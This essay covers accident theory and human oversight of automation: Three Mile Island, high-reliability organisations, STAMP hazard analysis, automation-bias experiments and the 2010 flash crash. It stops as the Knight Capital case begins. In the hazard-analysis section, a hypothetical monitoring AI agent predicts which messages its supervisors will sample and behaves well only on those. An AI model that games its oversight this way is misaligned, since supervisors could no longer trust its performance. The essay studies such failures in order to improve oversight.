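Perrow developed his theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In this type of reactor, pressurized water carries heat from the core to a second water circuit, where the heat makes steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water and steam, maintains the pressure in the first circuit. Operators had no instrument that measured the water level in the core, so they inferred it from the level in the pressurizer.

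The accident probably began when a faulty valve let water into equipment that purified the second circuit's water supply. The main pumps for that circuit stopped. Backup pumps started, but their water could not get through because workers had closed two valves for a routine test and not reopened them.

The first circuit could no longer get rid of its heat, so its pressure rose. A relief valve opened, as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and the reactor's cooling water began to escape.

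The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. After an earlier failure of the same valve, the plant had added a light to show its position, but the light showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close. Heat in the drain pipe behind the valve might have been another clue, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so readings from that pipe were unreliable.

Emergency pumps then began forcing water into the first circuit. The operators saw contradictory readings: pressure was falling in the core, but the water level in the pressurizer was rising. Steam was forming in the first circuit and pushing water up into the pressurizer, which the operators could not see. They had been trained to fear a full pressurizer, which can damage the plant, so they cut the emergency pumps back to about half even though the core needed as much water as possible.

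Other signals did little to correct this mistake. So many alarms were sounding that operators switched some off, and the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind. When the pressure suddenly jumped, they blamed a faulty instrument, which was reasonable because several instruments were faulty. One supervisor later testified that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about".

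The relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, about 32,000 gallons of water escaped in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the cooling system's capacity. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived realised what was happening. More than half of the core melted, but the containment building held.

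The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island said that the accident would have been insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but that this did not explain its fundamental causes. It also found the operators' training deficient. Perrow went further. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him as saying, "The system caused the accident, not the operators." He pointed out that people called the operators' choice an error only after learning what was wrong with the plant.

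Three Mile Island is strong evidence that sensible people can act on a mistaken understanding of a system, but weaker evidence that nobody could have prevented the accident. The same kind of valve had already failed at least 11 times at other plants. During one of those failures, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, operators also cut back the emergency pumps, but the reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity and escaped damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo warning against this mistake. The company was still debating the memo when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

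Perrow replied that warnings are easy to pick out only in hindsight. American nuclear plants sent their regulator about 2,000 reports a year, and nobody had a good system for analysing them. Some of Babcock & Wilcox's own experts feared that the memo's advice would overfill the pressurizer. The company sent the advice to every plant after the accident, but within months it proved dangerous at another plant, and experts revised it to be closer to the old instructions. This supports Perrow's view that no written rule covers every combination of faults. But that view doesn't explain why the light at the plant where the accident happened showed the signal sent to the valve instead of the valve's position, which would have been a problem under any instructions.

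### High-reliability organisations

While Perrow studied accidents, researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to avoid them. Roberts proposed calling an organisation "high reliability" if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Their cases included US Navy aircraft carriers and American air traffic control.

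*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reviews the features that these researchers credited for success. Leaders give safety the same priority as performance, and everyone agrees on this. Members learn from near misses and simulations as well as from accidents. The organisation keeps a clear chain of command but gives junior staff power in an emergency, so that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. It also has a lot of redundancy, meaning spare people and equipment that can take over a task. For example, at least three people share control over setting the gear that stops a landing aircraft. In Ashby's terms, most of these measures increase the range of responses available to the organisation.

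Dulac and colleagues doubt that these organisations refute Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors with limited contact between them, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send planes elsewhere. The high-reliability researchers wrote that their organisations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which is impossible by definition in an interactively complex system. NASA had no such knowledge of the Space Shuttle, which had more than 4,000 highly critical components and over 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

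They also criticise reliance on redundancy, which works only if the spare parts do not all fail for the same reason. On one airliner flying out of Miami, all three engines lost oil pressure because mechanics had left the seals off each engine's oil plugs.

These are good reasons not to copy an aircraft carrier's methods in a nuclear plant. But air traffic control also counts against Perrow's pessimism. He himself says it was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes loosened it, so designers can sometimes change a system's place on the grid.

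Scott Sagan compared the two schools in 1993, using accidents and near misses in the United States' nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow's encyclopedia entry, Sagan found that Perrow's theory explained these events better. Training was often ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, partly because each had its own interests to protect. Sagan later argued that redundancy can do more harm than good.

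Sagan's evidence does not settle the matter. None of these incidents led to an accidental nuclear war, which high-reliability researchers can credit to the organisations and followers of Perrow can attribute to luck.

### Whether Perrow's theory can be tested

Critics object that almost any record of accidents would fit Perrow's theory. The theory predicts that normal accidents are rare, so years of safe operation do not count against it. The grid also has no unit of measurement on either axis, so if a system that looks dangerous turns out to be safe, a defender can say it was loosely coupled all along. Dulac and colleagues' argument about aircraft carriers comes close to this, although they point to specific sources of slack.

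Perrow also excluded the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill from his category of normal accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. In a later essay, *Normal Accidents* in The Montreal Review, he added Fukushima to the exceptions and defined a normal accident as one that happens even though everyone tries hard to be safe. That definition is hard to apply, because after almost any accident investigators can find somebody who could have tried harder.

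His forecasts do not settle the question either. In 1981 he counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, and expected about 16 more within five years. He did not define "near accident" precisely enough for anyone to score this forecast. In 1984 he predicted a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl followed in 1986, but by his own account it was not the kind of accident his theory describes.

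The theory is more useful as a guide to design. Even if engineers cannot estimate how likely a normal accident is, they can ask whether operators see the true state of a valve, whether two backup systems share a weakness, and how long a fault takes to spread, and can use the answers to change the design.

### Leveson's account of accidents

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who wrote the 2011 critique with Dulac and Marais, agrees with Perrow about which features make systems dangerous but is more hopeful about dealing with them. Dulac and colleagues say that Perrow was wrong to consider only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a safe one, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. Like Ashby's second remedy, these changes reduce the number of disturbances that reach the operators. Engineers can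 limit the damage from accidents without foreseeing every one, just as a ship's designer can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship can sink.

These remedies often cost money or reduce performance. Companies choose tight coupling because it is efficient. For example, Perrow reports that Canada's reactors are said to be more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. So even if the accidents he describes are avoidable, an industry under competitive pressure may not avoid them.

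Leveson's theory, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Every system must stay within certain limits, called safety constraints, such as keeping a reactor's core covered with water. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce those constraints. Traditional analysis instead explains an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next, and aims to break the chain with more reliable parts, backups or barriers.

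NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its legs and software both worked correctly. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced stray electrical signals. The software treated these as evidence of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. Duplicating the legs or the software would not have helped, because the designers had failed to consider how the two would interact.

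Organisations can fail in the same way. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. Each decision could seem reasonable to the person who made it, but none of them knew how their decisions affected the others'. Perrow's theory also covers interactions, but it usually begins with parts that fail, while Leveson's covers systems in which no part has failed.

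STAMP also explains why a system can become dangerous without any obvious change. Staff may relax their checks after years without an accident, or keep relying on an outdated understanding of the system. Barrett and colleagues warn that fixing only the event that set off an accident leaves such weaknesses in place, so they recommend regular audits and checks whenever the system changes.

### Hazard analysis in four steps

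System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method based on STAMP for finding hazards before an accident happens. Barrett and colleagues apply it to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag bomb plots. Human operators supervise the agent.

The first step is to name the losses and hazards. Here the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a bomb threat that nobody identifies.

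The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who directs what and how they learn the results. The agent sends its flags to intelligence officers. Its supervisors check samples of flagged and unflagged messages and compare the flags with information from other sources. They can update the agent, change the terms it looks for, add another round of screening or take it out of service.

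The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe in four ways: the supervisor fails to take it when needed, takes it when not needed, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time. In this example, supervisors might leave a poor agent running, or update a good one unnecessarily and make it worse. They might withdraw a failing agent too late, or put it back into service too soon. Barrett and colleagues expect problems of timing and duration to be especially hard with AI, because it can work much faster than people.

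The last step is to ask why each unsafe action might happen. Supervisors might miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples, or depend on the agent too much to take it out of service. The agent might predict which messages supervisors will sample and behave well only on those.

In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the supervisors make matters worse by correcting the agent. The agent has found patterns in the data that predict bomb plots better than the supervisors' list of terms, so it stops flagging some messages that contain those terms. The supervisors find the unflagged messages, conclude that the agent is failing and make it follow the list again, and it then misses more threats than before. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they respond sensibly to what they can see. But a failing agent could also leave such messages unflagged, so they cannot simply trust the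 agent whenever it departs from their instructions.

The method helps people find possible failures but does not show how likely they are. Barrett and colleagues tested their version on one invented case and did not compare it with other methods. They describe their list of AI-related causes as preliminary and say that no method of hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. They also leave open whether their method would work for AI much more capable than people. They suggest that if no workable control structure exists for a system, the analysis might at least show designers that they should not build it.

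### What AI adds

The engineers who designed Three Mile Island could not foresee every interaction, but they had plans of the plant and had chosen what each part was for. AI developers choose a model's training data and methods, but its behaviour emerges from training. Nobody writes that behaviour down in advance, so nobody can make the full list of what might go wrong that Ashby's calculation requires. Small changes can also have wide effects. Barrett and colleagues suggest that adding one keyword to the chat monitor's instructions might change how it judges other messages and make it less accurate overall.

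Supervisors can also misjudge what an AI system can do. They may give it work it cannot handle if they overestimate it, or rely on safeguards built for a weaker system if they underestimate it. An update can make a correct judgement wrong, which is a smaller problem with a valve or a pump.

Adding AI agents to a system increases the number of possible interactions. Ten agents that can all communicate form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950, not counting larger groups. Ashby's law does not imply that every pair is dangerous, and designers can reduce the number by restricting which agents communicate. But a supervisor who checks each agent separately would miss problems that arise only between them, like the one between the Mars lander's legs and software. Barrett and colleagues' analysis excludes multi-agent systems, so it offers little help with them.

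Adding a second AI system to check the first is a form of redundancy, and it has the same weakness as the airliner's engines. Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if important institutions all depend on the same models, they may also fail together, so that one cannot easily step in for another.

Many AI systems can explain their decisions in ordinary language, but an explanation is another output of the system and may not describe what caused the decision. The light at Three Mile Island had a similar defect, because it showed the signal sent to the valve and operators took it for the valve's position. Engineers could fix that by putting a sensor on the valve. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the nearest equivalent is to compare the agent's flags with intelligence from other sources. That comparison doesn't depend on the agent's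 account, but it can reveal a missed plot only if another source has uncovered it.

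## Automation bias and the failure to notice errors

The operators at Three Mile Island had no instrument that showed the water level in the core. But people supervising automated systems also miss errors when they can see reliable evidence of them. Psychologists have studied this mostly through single decisions, in which a machine offers a diagnosis, grade or alert and a person accepts or rejects it.

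Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice that other available information contradicts. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, even though the engine's other instruments read normal. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a pilot who relies on the autopilot may not notice the aircraft drifting from its planned altitude, even though the altimeter shows it.

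Complacency means monitoring a system less closely when it has usually been right, while automation bias concerns what the person then does or fails to do. A complacent pilot who stops looking at the altimeter is likely to make errors of omission.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count a failure to catch a machine's mistake as automation bias only if the person could reasonably have found and used the contradicting evidence. They discuss Lavender, an AI system that proposed targets to the Israeli military during the war in Gaza. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some of its proposals. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the wrongful deaths came from misuse of the system, not from automation bias.

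### The flight-simulation experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did the same task with and without a computerised aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a particular button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

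Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no alert for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no alert, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted every one. One student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

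Skitka writes in *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, that the students on average believed the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Overestimating the aid's reliability therefore does not explain these errors.

In Skitka's report, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Those with the aid averaged about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The published abstract states that the students without the aid did better, but that is true only of those 12 events.

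These were students at a basic simulator, but professional pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, though they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In an earlier simulation by Mosier and colleagues (1992), which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, pilots received an instruction from an automated checklist to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a paper checklist.

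### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the system without looking at evidence that would have contradicted it, from strong automation bias, in which the person has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway. A prompt to check the evidence and enough time to do so may be all that is needed to correct the weak form, but they would not help someone who saw the evidence and trusted the system more.

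They illustrate the weak form with an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with simulated software. In simpler cases, wrong advice from the software increased errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) observed the strong form of automation bias when they asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own judgement for a conflicting AI recommendation. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. Time pressure made such mistakes larger but not more frequent.

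It's difficult to prove that strong automation bias is a bias. Someone who defers to a more reliable adviser will sometimes give up a correct answer for a wrong one and still do better overall. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when people rely on a system more than its performance justifies, even if they feel unsure of themselves. This standard is reasonable but applies to a long run of decisions, so a single bad outcome cannot show that someone trusted a system too much. The pathologists' results are also weak evidence of excessive trust, because a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance.

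A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) gives better evidence. Players used a partner's record to judge whether the partner would cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, only 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did when they were advised to cooperate and the advice was labelled "AI". Advice labelled "expert" had no significant effect, so the players were not deferring to just any adviser.

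Researchers disagree about why automation bias happens. Some think people use the machine's output as a shortcut to save the effort of looking for information. Others think people trust machines too much, a view that Jovchevski and colleagues also find in Romeo and Conti (2025). The flight simulation favours the first explanation, because the students underrated the aid and still failed to check it. The trust game favours the second, because its players had already seen the evidence and made up their minds. Both may be right, since the first fits weak automation bias and the second fits strong automation bias.

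### Ability to tell errors apart and readiness to object

Suppose a clerk checks software's readings of invoices and objects when one looks odd enough. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, describes the clerk with two numbers. The first measures how well the clerk can tell wrong readings from right ones, which depends on how different they look. The second is the threshold, or how odd a reading must look before the clerk objects.

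A count of caught errors cannot separate the two. Imagine three clerks:

| | Wrong readings caught | Right readings questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 16% |
| Ben | 50% | 2% |
| Carl | 50% | 50% |

Ben and Carl catch the same share of errors, but Carl objects to right readings as often as wrong ones. Ben tells them apart as well as Ana does and only objects less readily. In the standard model, how odd a reading seems follows one bell curve for right readings and another for wrong ones. The two curves are two standard deviations apart for Ana and Ben, and they coincide for Carl. Ben could catch as many errors as Ana by objecting more readily, if the firm accepts more needless objections, whereas Carl needs training or better information to tell right readings from wrong ones.

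The best threshold depends on costs. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use a rule of this kind for radiologists deciding whether to recommend treatment. Applied to the clerks, it is:

object if the odds of an error > cost of a needless objection ÷ cost of a missed error

If missing an error does ten times as much harm as objecting needlessly, a clerk should object once the probability of an error exceeds about 9% (odds of 1 to 10). That probability depends on how unusual the reading looks and on how common errors are. When errors are rare, even a fairly unusual reading is probably correct, so the clerk needs stronger evidence before objecting.

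The table shows what happens to a clerk with Ana's ability who always follows this rule.

| Errors per 1,000 readings | Errors caught | Right readings questioned | Errors missed per 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 17% | 15 |
| 10 | 44% | 1.6% | 5.6 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.9 |

The clerk's ability and the relative harm of a missed error are the same in every row. The clerk catches a smaller share of rare errors only because objecting more often would do more harm than good. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove automation bias. A clerk who overrates the software, however, is biased. For example, if 10 readings in 1,000 are wrong but the clerk believes only one is, the clerk will catch about 10% of the errors instead of 44%.

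The calculation also assumes that the clerk looks at every reading. People who rarely find anything wrong may stop looking, which lowers the catch rate further. A clerk who skips half the invoices will catch half as many errors, however skilled they are. The students who missed events in the flight simulation probably had not looked either. A gauge in its red zone is hard to mistake for anything else, and Skitka counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button.

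### Experts as checkers

Experienced people are also subject to automation bias, so organisations can't solve it just by giving the checking to senior staff. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which wrong recommendations from a decision-support system significantly reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the system. But Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that more experienced pilots made more errors of omission. One possible reason is that experience improves people's own judgement but also gives them years of seeing the automation work.

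Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether experts treat a machine's mistake differently from a person's. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The fair grade was 8 in one version, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 in the other, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

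| | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Grade too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjustment for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds, the AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points, or 22%, when the grade was too harsh. It made no significant difference when the grade was too lenient.

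The teachers failed mostly because people stay close to the first number they see, and the AI label made this only somewhat worse. A teacher who left the harsh grade alone would have been 3 points off. Teachers who thought a colleague had given it were still 1.4 points off on average, even with the right and wrong answers listed in front of them.

The effect of the label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology supervise it better. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

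Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. The study's statistical analysis supports this, since how able the teachers thought the grader was explained most of the label's effect. But the teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions, and they gave these ratings only after grading the work. The explanation is therefore much less certain than the effect.

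The study's task was also unusually clear. Real grading seldom comes with a list of correct answers. Goulas and colleagues say that uncertainty and fatigue could make teachers either rely more on AI or think harder for themselves.

### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice that they should take. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of how likely each abnormality was. They judged the radiologists and the AI against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. They measured ability by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with an abnormality gets a higher rating than one without. This measure does not depend on anyone's threshold, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance.

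The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's would have scored 0.88. Yet seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though they moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

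The average combines two opposite effects, since the AI's estimates helped when it was confident that nothing was wrong and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the evidence.

The first was giving the AI too little weight. Someone who combines two independent pieces of evidence correctly adds their logarithms with a weight of 1 each. The radiologists behaved roughly like this:

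log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then supplies independent evidence that should multiply those odds by nine, making them 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. With the weights above, the radiologist ends up at about 34%.

The radiologists also counted some evidence twice. They and the AI were assessing the same X-ray, so if a faint shadow slightly raised both their estimate and the AI's, the AI's estimate added little new information, but the radiologists treated it as independent evidence. When the AI put the chance of an abnormality between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although they should have lowered them.

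Fact-checkers can also rely too little on AI. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, told Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* that people sometimes overrode an AI that put the chance of a statement being true at 95%. When the AI was most confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information, but they also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The same person can therefore check less carefully and still reject good advice.

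These results are compatible with the evidence for automation bias because the experiments measure different things. Studies of automation bias usually plant errors and count how often people follow them. The radiology experiment measured whether people gave the AI the right weight across all its estimates, good and bad. A radiologist who gives the AI only a quarter of the proper weight will still sometimes make a mistake by following it. But telling that radiologist to trust AI less would also reduce the benefit when the AI is confident and right.

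Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. Their evidence comes from one 2019 AI model that reads only X-rays, so the best division of work may differ for newer systems. The study is still strong evidence that a person and a machine together do not necessarily do better than either alone.

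### Warnings and explanations

The simplest remedy is to warn people that the system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong on 10, all with the same mix of colours. The experimenters then switched the AI off and gave participants 25 more samples to see whether they would keep making its mistake.

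In the first experiment, one group learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another learned that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors. The third experiment also included a group that received the warning but no AI advice. The table shows how often each group misjudged the kind of sample on which the AI was always wrong.

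| Experiment | Group | With AI | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but the same wording made no significant difference in the third while people were using the AI. People using the AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked alone. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people later, because once the AI was off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group that had worked alone, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from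 each other then either, so the evidence for lasting protection is weak.

In the first experiment, the wording mattered less than the averages suggest, because the only significant difference was between people who had heard "20% wrong" and people who had heard no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The group that heard no figure gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate, 22% against a true rate of 17%. Like the students in the flight simulator, they knew roughly how unreliable the system was but still followed its mistakes.

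The warnings in the first experiment did not make people worse at judging the samples where the AI was right. That is encouraging, but the task was easy enough for people working alone to get almost everything right. In signal detection terms, they could already spot the errors and only needed to be readier to object. Where errors are hard to see, a warning would probably lead people to reject more good advice along with the bad.

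The evidence for explanations as a remedy has been disappointing so far, although they seem more promising because a person who can see why a system gave its answer might notice where the reasoning fails. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together. Individual studies have had mixed results. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An explanation can also make a mistake seem understandable without helping people catch the next one. In an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), people trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

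Holding people accountable for their results reduced errors in at least one experiment. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people who knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both omission and commission, but people who had to account only for how well they tracked a target did not. Accountability has to cover checking the automation, or it may draw attention away from that task.

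Other proposals would change what the system shows. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest prompts that make users reflect before accepting a recommendation, and alerts when a particular recommendation may be unreliable. They recommend these only where there is time to think. Such alerts could help people pick out errors, which a general warning cannot do, but only if the system can detect which of its recommendations are doubtful. Moehring suggests training AI to concentrate on information that people do not already use. Megalokonomou argues that people need practice in recognising how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, and her team is developing such training for teachers.

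### When a worse checker goes with a safer system

Safety can improve even as people catch a smaller share of a system's errors, although that decline looks like a loss of control. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in every 1,000 decisions and its supervisor catches 70% of them, missing three. After an upgrade, the system makes only one error in 1,000. The supervisor now sees so few errors that the catch rate falls to 30%, and on average the supervisor misses 0.7 errors in every 1,000 decisions. The supervisor has become much worse at checking, but the people who depend on these decisions suffer less than a quarter as many errors.

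This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. If the remaining errors are on average more than about 4.3 times as harmful as the earlier ones (3 ÷ 0.7), the upgrade has made matters worse. That could happen if the upgrade removed common slips, such as misspelt names in medical records, but left a rare tendency to recommend a fatal dose, which the supervisor would then miss most of the time.

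The upgrade also reduces the number of errors the supervisor stops, from seven in every 1,000 decisions checked to 0.3, or about one in every 3,300. That probably doesn't justify a full-time job if the errors are misspelt names. The job is worth keeping if they are fatal doses, but the supervisor would do more good by checking every unusually high dose against the patient's records than by reading all 1,000 decisions with the same divided attention.

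## Reviewing machines that act fast and in large numbers

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose control of a machine because they are slower than it is, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. They may be able to work out what it did and why, but only after it has finished, when their criticism can no longer prevent harm. Wiener compared them to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall.

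In simple cases, the harm that a faulty machine does before people stop it is:

harm = harm per second × seconds needed to notice, decide and act

A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before touching the brake. Likewise, if a machine that is doing harm works ten times as fast, it does ten times as much harm before people respond.

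People also have to know when to stop a machine. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could halt production at any moment, but might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have ended six months earlier. This could happen even if the factory were not especially fast, because the owner learns of the mistake too late.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they should make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want. Stock markets later had to apply similar advice to automated trading.

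### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed, then largely recovered within minutes. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement by Bart Chilton of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator.

A mutual fund company then began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's position in the contracts so far that year. Instead of having someone manage the sale, the company used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless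 of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

This rule could create a feedback loop. If the market traded 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 4,500 in the next. If nervous traders then passed contracts rapidly among themselves and volume doubled, the program would aim to sell 9,000, even though no new buyers wanted to keep them. High volume is usually a sign that a market can absorb a large sale, but in a panic it can be a sign that the market can't. The program finished in about 20 minutes, selling an average of roughly $205 million a minute.

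The main share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell a further 5–6% within minutes, according to the regulators' summary quoted by TraderPlanet. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down. Chilton blamed no single culprit. Traders who profit from price differences between markets had moved to other exchanges, and the disruption spread with them.

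At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at CME Group's exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, interrupting the fall in prices. Terrence Duffy (2010) of CME told the US Senate that trading resumed at 1,056.75 and that the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to review the pending orders, but it gave traders and their programs time to enter, change or cancel orders while the price stood still. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and the rebound may have had another cause, but the timing makes this explanation plausible.

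Other safeguards did not help. The circuit breakers that halt the entire market after a large enough fall were not triggered, according to regulators quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned from the Flash Crash*. Many firms also had their own rules for pausing trading. These rules protect the individual firm, but if many firms pause at once, they withdraw their offers to buy from a market that already lacks buyers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, worked with exchanges on a narrower limit that pauses trading in an individual share if its price moves too far.

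### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In November 2010, the SEC also adopted a rule for brokers whose systems connect directly to an exchange. These brokers must have controls that block erroneous orders and stop the firm from exceeding preset financial limits. Knight Capital was already subject to this rule on 1 August 2012, when its new trading software failed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

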